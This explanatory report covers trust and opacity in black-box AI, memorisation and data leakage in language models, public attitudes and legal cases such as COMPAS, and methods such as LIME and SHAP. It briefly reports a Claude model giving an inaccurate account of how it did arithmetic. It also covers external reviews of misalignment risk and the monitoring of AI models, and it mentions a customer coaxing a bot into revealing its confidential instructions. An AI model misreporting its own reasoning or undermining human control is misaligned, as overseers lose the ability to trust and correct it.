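# Trust and explanation in black-box AI models, and how language models leak data

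## What makes an AI model a black box, and what does it mean to trust one?

A black-box model is an AI model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot, because its owner keeps it secret, it is too complex, or both. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though a bank's credit-scoring system can be just as opaque. Users cannot check the reasoning behind a black-box model's answer, so they have to decide on other grounds whether to believe it. Nobody can simply list which parts of its training text the model has kept, either, and these may include home addresses, medical details or pages of copyrighted books.

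### How a language model gets its weights

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the system picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

Training uses text that already exists, and the text supplies its own answers. *Not all heroes wear capes* is the example in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a programming tutorial. If each word counts as one token, the inputs are "not, all, heroes, wear" and the correct outputs are the same sentence shifted by one place: "all, heroes, wear, capes". A sentence of N tokens therefore gives N − 1 small prediction problems. The score for the whole sentence, called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that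 the model gave to each correct token:

loss = −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program works out which small change to each adjustable number in the model would have lowered the loss, and makes those changes.

Those adjustable numbers are called weights. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. MicroGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does all of this in about 200 lines of code with 4,192 weights. Commercial models follow the same principles with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens, according to the primer *Understanding language model mechanisms through the MicroGPT framework* (2026). Developers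 then adjust the weights further by training the model on chosen examples and rewarding good outputs.

A patient student can read the whole procedure, but nobody can read the resulting model in the same way. A model's file contains billions of unlabelled decimal numbers, and a single number may play a part in answers about both tax law and poetry. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it is writing about its own kind of product.

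Researchers have since made headway. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced some of the steps one Claude model takes between question and answer. But the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to analyze a few dozen words. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, still described the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

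Text that a language model has memorized is also hard to find. A database keeps a customer's address in a row that someone can look up and delete, but a model has no such row. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied passages that a language model could recite word for word. They concluded that these passages are hard to pinpoint in the weights and probably spread widely through them.

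### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

"Black box" refers to several different obstacles to understanding a model, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), an essay on machine-learning systems such as spam filters, sorts these obstacles into three kinds.

Some AI models are black boxes because companies deliberately hide how they work, either to keep competitors from copying them or to keep people from gaming them. This is common among AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, and that developers have incentives to keep that information private, though some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. A law or contract can open this kind of black box by giving an auditor access.

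A model can also be a black box because people lack the technical skill to understand it. Few people can read code or statistics, so publishing them helps specialists understand a system, but hardly anyone else. Education helps, and so do experts who act for the public.

Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from the model itself. Machine learning finds whatever combination of many thousands of small signals works best, and that combination need not correspond to any reason a person would give. Even an expert with full access and unlimited time faces this obstacle. OLMo-2, the family of language models that Merullo and colleagues used, shows how this opacity differs from secrecy. Anyone may inspect its weights and training text, yet finding where it stores a passage took a research project. When people demand that companies "open the black box", they usually mean disclosure, but disclosing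 a large language model leaves them with billions of numbers still to interpret.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an act. Research on automation separates the two, mostly following Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). The review defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a suggested diagnosis.

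Beliefs about a system shape how much a person trusts it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. People also rely on AI to save time or lighten their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so heavy use does not prove that they trust it much. A questionnaire about trust and a log of what people did can therefore differ for the same system, and both can be correct.

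Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than the person using it, and means how capably and reliably the system does its job. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches that capability, and they give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its navigation system too much. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, which is still useful advice for people selling AI products.

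Lee and See say trust can rest on a system's performance (what it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Opacity mainly affects process. A user of a black-box model can still look at its track record and its maker's stated aims, but cannot judge whether its way of reaching an answer suits the case at hand. This matters because trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile.

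The review also distinguishes trustworthy automation from what it calls trustable automation, whose abilities and limits users can judge well. The two can conflict because the most reliable system may need algorithms so complex that users cannot tell when it is about to fail. A simpler and somewhat weaker system might then serve them better. Lee and See left this trade-off as an open research question, and it has since become one of the main disputes about AI.

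For AI that gives advice, researchers now use a stricter notion than a well-matched general level of trust. They call it appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and warns against taking good results as evidence of good judgement. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor accepts all its advice. The doctor makes 90 correct decisions, perhaps more than any doctor would make alone, but has over-relied ten times without noticing. The doctor can use the 90% track record to decide how much to trust the model in general, but needs information about each case to identify the ten wrong answers. Much of the hope people place in explanations is that they will supply this information.

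### What counts as an explanation

The easiest way to explain a model's outputs is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output without a separate explanation. For example, a lender might add points for income and years in a job, subtract points for missed payments, and approve everyone above a fixed total. A rejected applicant could redo the sum to see why they were turned down.

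Suppose the lender switches to a neural network with millions of weights. The applicant can now get only a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Many of these explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a score for its part in the output, such as −0.4 for missed payments and +0.1 for income. The points table determined the decision directly, but these similar-looking scores only estimate how the network reached its output, since nobody followed it step by step. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what actually produced the output, and an explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful.

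When researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59, they found that one path of computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The two combined to give the correct answer, 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as in school arithmetic. That method is valid, but the model had not used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them in some other way.

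Explanations also differ in scope. Some cover one decision, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. Others cover the whole model, such as how it treats applicants with missed payments. An explanation of either kind can mislead readers about the other. In a complex model, a missed payment may lead to one applicant's refusal and barely affect the next applicant's result, because its effect depends on everything else in the file. The distinction hardly matters for the points table, since readers can find both explanations on the same page.

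### Memorisation, extraction and context leakage

When a chatbot outputs private information, the text may have come from its weights or from material someone had just given it, and these two problems require different fixes.

Memorisation is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights. It has several formal definitions, and its sign is that the model gives that text an unusually high probability. On a broad sample of text, the larger OLMo-2 model that Merullo and colleagues tested gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about one in 19. At that rate, its chance of producing a particular 50-token passage is about one in 10^64. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 instead, the chance is about 60%. General skill at English could not plausibly explain such a high probability for, say, a paragraph containing a stranger's address. The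 training objective favours memorisation because the loss on a passage reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives every correct next token a probability of 1.

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised, word for word or nearly so. The usual test, which Merullo and colleagues also used, is to feed the model the first few dozen tokens of a training document, take the most probable token at every step, and compare the result with the rest of the document. A model can memorise text that nobody has yet found a way to extract, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text.

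Context leakage is the disclosure of data that a model received while in use, such as prompts, documents or stored chats. For example, a shop might put its confidential discount rules into the instructions of its customer-service bot, and a customer might persuade the bot to repeat them. Retraining the model on cleaner data would not have prevented this leak, because the rules were never in its weights.

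### One set of weights

Memorised data and the reasons for an answer are both in the model's weights. Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to separate them. They measured how sharply the model's average loss rises when its weights shift in different directions. The loss rises steeply along directions used by many different inputs, but looks flat along those used by only a few passages, because their effects largely cancel out in the average. When the team removed the flat directions from three layers of a model with seven billion weights, its exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

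Logical reasoning barely changed after the edit, with scores at 95 to 106% of their earlier level. Scores for recalling facts without a source to consult fell to 74 to 86% of their earlier level, and scores for mathematics fell to 66 to 74%. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model set out every step as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The model may have partly memorised its arithmetic, or exact calculation may depend on similarly narrow directions; the experiment does not show which.

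*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this sort of entanglement. It analyses a simplified mathematical model in which training can store a passage either in a separate component or by slightly shifting the features that carry general ability. Under the paper's conditions, the second method needs weights that are no larger overall, and often smaller, and removing the passage afterwards risks damaging the general ability too. The OLMo-2 result is milder than that worst case, since reasoning survived. But the researchers could not remove the recited text without changing anything else, and someone who wants to read the reasons for an answer has to look for them in the same weights.

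## Does opacity make people trust AI less, and should it?

Many people say they distrust AI, but the large surveys give little idea of how much of that distrust comes from opacity, because pollsters mostly ask about other things.

### What the surveys measure

In the largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The team's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), reports that 66% used AI regularly, while about half did not feel they understood it or knew when and how it was used. That last finding is the most relevant to opacity, but it concerns what respondents know about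 AI in general, not whether anyone can read a model's reasons.

Newer surveys come no closer to showing whether opacity makes people trust AI less. For *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), the polling firm Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted particular AI brands "to do the right thing". Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers concern, excitement and trust in regulators in 25 countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that 53% of people across 30 countries were nervous about AI products and 52% were excited about them, so some people must be both. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several such surveys and concludes that nervousness is growing even though majorities in most countries expect more benefit than harm.

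Differences between countries suggest that much of the distrust of AI has little to do with opacity. Audacy's *Only a third of Americans trust AI* reported Edelman Trust Barometer figures in which 72% of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Yet Chinese language models are no easier to interpret than American ones. Economic hopes and confidence in government are more likely explanations. Ipsos found that excitement about AI tended to be highest in countries where people expected it to help the economy.

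### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

To find out whether opacity itself matters, researchers have to vary it or ask what people would give up to avoid it. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, did this in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. They told participants that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decision in non-technical terms. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how important this was for twenty real uses of AI, "even if it performs accurately".

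The average rating was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important". In an earlier American sample, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. It made no significant difference whether the AI decided by itself or only advised a person. In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote five scenarios, such as allocating vaccines, to vary the stakes and the scarcity of the resource separately. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

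The researchers then asked participants to choose between explanation and accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers favoured accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 people and −0.32 in a representative sample of 1,344. People leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high or resources scarce, though in the larger sample these differences were tiny. Those were also the situations in which people most wanted an explanation.

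This is less contradictory than it sounds, since a person facing a serious diagnosis may want everything about the system to be better. The slider also tilted the choice toward accuracy, because its explainable end offered an AI that was "not at all accurate", and hardly anyone would want such a system to hand out vaccines. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which emphasized mistakes, may have inflated accuracy's appeal. A real hospital is more likely to have to choose between two good systems, one slightly better and much harder to explain.

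Members of the public who had longer to think gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 jurors who deliberated for five days. Jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability as much or more. One of their reasons was that explanations can help people learn and improve their prospects. For example, a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, whereas a patient mostly wants a correct diagnosis.

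All of these participants were judging systems they did not have to use. Opacity can also change behaviour, even when little is at stake. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on a joke-recommending AI that seemed opaque to them, although they knew it outperformed humans. Opacity seems to reduce trust in AI somewhat, but many people will accept it for better results, especially in medicine.

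### Errors and biases that users cannot see

Whether people are right to overlook opacity depends partly on what can go wrong unnoticed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. On new images from the same two systems, the model had a 93% chance of ranking a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia. That figure fell to 82% at a third hospital system.

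The networks could have scored well without detecting pneumonia. They could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and guessing "pneumonia" for everyone at the first system would have scored 86%. A doctor who saw only the networks' answers at the first two hospitals would have had no reason to worry. These networks were small by current standards, but larger models can take the same kind of shortcut.

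Opacity can also hide bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial score that many American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The score did not use race, but it used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the score rated Black patients as less needy. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could work this out because they had a hospital's records of inputs, scores and later health, which no patient had.

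### COMPAS and the right to argue back

People affected by a decision also complain that they cannot argue with reasons they never see. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret.

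In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the report containing it carried written warnings, including one that the weighting of its factors was secret. That warning may make a judge more cautious, but it gives a defendant nothing specific to dispute.

In *Code of Silence*, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler (2017) described Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez discovered that one answer on his questionnaire was wrong, but without access to the formula, he could not show how much that answer had mattered.

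Outsiders could still study COMPAS to some extent despite its secrecy. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who was later charged with new crimes. Among those who were not, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equal in both respects. Journalists could therefore measure how the scores differed between groups without seeing the formula, but Rodríguez needed to know how it had used his own answers.

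Officials can also use opacity to avoid blame. Nussberger and colleagues recall a Covid-19 vaccine rollout in which administrators got priority over frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### Taking a developer's word for it

With large language models, outsiders often have to judge a company's statements about its own product. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their main models and what happens after release. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. The companies disclosed least about training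 data, computing power and how people use the models. Without the training data, an outsider can hardly judge what a model might have memorised.

Safety claims raise the same problem with more at stake. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had more information than the public did.

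The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. On that point, a careful reader of the published report would have trusted the company too much. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither.

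Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some material because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing everything, Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In one of the first results, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders without access could not have raised such a specific disagreement with much confidence.

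METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers now have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR is not selling the model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that such trust is still a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to test. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot help develop better methods.

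### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand to see inside a model, at least in medicine. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use these drugs because they have good evidence of their effects. Plausible theories about the body have often proved incomplete or wrong. London concludes that hospitals should insist that an AI system be carefully tested for a specific use, and that preferring a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

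*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that people can be justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. Their signs of reliability include formal checks of the software, stable results when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. They add that a justified belief is not enough to decide what a doctor should do, because treatment also depends on what the patient values.

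But a model can be reliable in one hospital and not in the next, as the pneumonia study found. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, had reported that its sepsis model ranked patients correctly 76 to 83% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients and found that it ranked them correctly only 63% of the time and missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. London could fairly answer that better testing exposed the fault and that nobody had to read the model's reasons to find it. But the test had to come from someone other than the seller, so even trusting a model for its reliability requires a good deal of openness about evidence.

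The comparison with drugs can also count against opacity. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain for answers that people gain without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism may work well by itself but cause dangerous side effects when taken with another drug. AI systems that feed into one another may similarly cause harm in combination, even if each passes its own test.

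Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that a system's accuracy in tests does not guarantee that it will benefit patients. A doctor has to interpret the output and combine it with the rest of what they know about the case, and may do this better with a somewhat less accurate system whose reasoning is visible. If so, the more accurate system could lead to worse care. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations improve people's decisions, and the results may differ between kinds of explanation.

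The case for relying on test results is strongest where mistakes are soon discovered and someone independent counts them, as with many diagnoses. It is weaker for parole, because a board never learns whether a prisoner it kept inside would have reoffended. Test results help little with the catastrophic risks that METR examined, because nobody can let AI disasters happen repeatedly to measure how often they occur. Good average results also don't give someone in Rodríguez's position a way to correct an error in their own case.

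### Fluent chatbots and too much trust

Chatbots are among the most opaque AI systems in use, but they create the opposite problem: many people accept what they write without checking. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, as The New Times noted. These figures are consistent with only 46% being willing to trust AI, because people can rely on it without trusting it much.

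Some people do trust AI, and for poor reasons. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and an older language model had written the rest. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the sources apart. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow advice that could have harmed them.

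Current models make fewer medical mistakes than the one in that experiment, but their errors are still hard to spot for the same reason. A person's clear, detailed answer is a fair sign that they know the subject, because it is hard to write one otherwise, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch, since a user who has read fifty correct answers has little reason to check the next one.

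## How do methods explain a single decision of an opaque model?

The best-known methods for explaining a single decision of a black-box model fall into four families, each giving a different kind of explanation. Most of the methods are older than today's chatbots, and they work best on models that produce a score or a label, such as a credit rating or the name of the object in a photo.

### One refused loan

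Suppose a lender's model scores applicants between 0 and 1 using only their income and debt. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.50. One applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and scores 0.40, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns £30,000 and owes £5,000, and the average score is 0.30.

The applicant cannot see the model's formula, but here it is for incomes up to £50,000, with income I and debt D in thousands of pounds:

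score = 0.10 + 0.01 × I − 0.05 × D + 0.001 × I × D

Because of the last term, debt lowers the score less for people who earn more. Real models are far too large to write out, but a short formula lets readers check each method's result.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How does the score change in cases close to this one? | Outputs only |
| SHAP | How much did each input move the score away from the average? | Outputs only, though faster versions use the model's internals |
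| Saliency map | Which inputs would affect the score most if they changed slightly? | Internals |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each input contribute to the difference from a chosen starting point? | Internals |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would have altered the decision? | Outputs only, though internals speed up the search |

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which describes a model's behaviour only near the case being explained. It does this because a complex model may behave quite simply near any single case, just as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight.

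The program first makes many altered copies of the application, often thousands, and runs each one through the model. A copy with an income of £42,000 and the same debt scores 0.44, and a copy with the original income and £12,000 of debt scores 0.38. The program then gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance d from the real application x:

weight(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

The user picks σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is £5,000, the copy with an income of £42,000 has a weight of 0.85. A copy with an income of £48,000 and £3,000 of debt has a weight of about 0.01, so it hardly counts.

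Finally, the program looks for a simple model g that matches the black-box model f as closely as possible on the copies that count. It picks the g that minimises

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for g and set a limit on how many features each could include. For the loan, LIME would find that each extra £1,000 of income adds about 0.02 to the score, and each extra £1,000 of debt takes off about 0.01. The hidden formula gives the same slopes for this applicant.

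To explain a decision about a text, LIME makes copies of the text with words deleted. For a photo, it makes copies with patches greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model sorted 94% of the messages it had not seen correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. They could not have learned this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

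LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear near the case in question and that the parts of the input LIME varies are the ones that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia photos "retro", greying out patches cannot explain why, because the sepia tint is everywhere. LIME also alters its copies of the input at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many variants that try to fix such problems, usually by making something else worse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a kind of decision tree, which can capture curved relationships that a linear model misses.

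### SHAP and Shapley values

LIME's slopes don't show how much of the applicant's score came from income and how much from debt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) to measure this. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and treats the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings.

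Suppose someone has to guess the applicant's score and learns the inputs one at a time. Before learning any, they would guess the average, 0.30. Their best guess would be 0.45 if they knew only the income, 0.20 if they knew only the debt, and 0.40 if they knew both.

Income raises the guess by 0.15 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.45) and by 0.20 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.40). Income's Shapley value is the average of these, +0.175. Debt lowers the guess by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.075. The two values add up to +0.10, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

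With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. For input i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

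Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties that an explanation ought to have:

- **Local accuracy:** the inputs' values and the average add up to the score.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets a value of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its value does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" considers explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up. It uses earlier results from game theory to prove that, among these explanations, only Shapley values have all three of local accuracy, missingness and consistency. LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

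This proof doesn't define what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. It usually treats the inputs as independent, so it combines this applicant's income with debts from any of the other applicants. But people with higher incomes may also borrow more. If applicants who earn £40,000 owe £8,000 on average, the expected score given that income is 0.42 rather than 0.45. The most general version of SHAP assumes independence by default (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

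Users also have to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and this choice can reverse the explanation. Many American lenders use approved applicants, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab developed through discussions with banks. Suppose a typical approved applicant earns £50,000, owes £5,000 and scores 0.60. Compared with that person, the refused applicant has a Shapley value of −0.175 for income and −0.025 for debt. Income was the applicant's strong point in the first comparison but is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the application are the same. Both results are correct, but the second is more useful in a refusal letter because the applicant wants to know what separates them from people who got a loan.

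### Why SHAP needs shortcuts

An exact calculation requires an expected score for every possible group of known inputs. Each input is either known or unknown, so n inputs make 2ⁿ groups. The loan's two inputs make four groups, ten inputs make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion. Each expected score may be an average over hundreds of applicants.

Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which turns the problem into a linear regression similar to LIME's. It replaces LIME's weights with a formula that makes the regression produce Shapley values. For a group with s known inputs out of n, the weight is

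(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size. With 15 inputs, a group with one known input has a weight of 1/15, and a group with seven has a weight of about 1/25,740. The very small and very large groups count most because they show what an input does almost alone or almost last. When there are few inputs, the program goes through every group, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. Otherwise it takes a random sample of them, and the result is an estimate.

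Programs can avoid sampling if they have access to the inside of a suitable model. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, calculates exact values without its running time growing exponentially, according to *TRACE* (2026). This matters in practice because banks and insurers use such models widely.

Estimates also improve when programs sample each group together with its opposite, all the inputs that the group left out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because only the differences between opposite groups affect Shapley values, and everything else is noise. In the loan example, income's value is half the difference between "income only" and "debt only" (0.45 − 0.20) plus half the difference between "both" and "neither" (0.40 − 0.30), which is again 0.175. The team's estimator, OddSHAP, fits only these differences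 and was the most accurate in their benchmark when it could take many samples. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves on Kernel SHAP in a related way, by adding terms for inputs that act jointly.

### Saliency maps

A neural network's owner can get an explanation more directly by calculating gradients, the slopes that show how an output would respond to a small change in each input. The calculation that training uses to adjust the weights can also produce these gradients.

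Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain what a network recognised in photos. They took the score for one label, such as "dog", and calculated its gradient for every pixel:

saliency of pixel i = | ∂(score for the label) / ∂xᵢ |

For colour images, they kept the largest of a pixel's three colour values. Brighter points on the map mark pixels where a small change would affect the score more. Making a map takes only one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME took about ten minutes to explain one decision of a large image network in 2016.

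The researchers then used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had not been trained on object locations. Under the rules of a 2013 competition, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on locations. The maps evidently contained real information about which parts of an image the network used.

For the loan, the slopes are 0.02 per £1,000 of income and, ignoring the minus sign, 0.01 per £1,000 of debt. LIME gave nearly the same numbers because it estimates these slopes without looking inside the model. Slopes can also mislead. Suppose a different model's score rises with income up to £50,000 and then stays level. For someone who earns £60,000, the slope is zero, so a saliency map would suggest that income didn't affect the score, even though the score depended heavily on it.

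### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by adding up slopes along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b, such as a completely black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The value of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) ] dα

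The integral is the average slope along the path as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The method multiplies this average by the total change in the input. For the person who earns £60,000, the path crosses the range where income still affects the output, so income gets credit.

In the loan example, the path can run from the average applicant to the refused one. Along this path, the slope for income rises from 0.015 to 0.020 per £1,000, with an average of 0.0175. Income changes by £10,000, so its value is +0.175. The slope for debt averages −0.015 per £1,000 over a change of £5,000, so debt's value is −0.075. As with SHAP, the values always add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. In practice, a program averages the slope at 20 to 300 points along the path instead of solving the integral.

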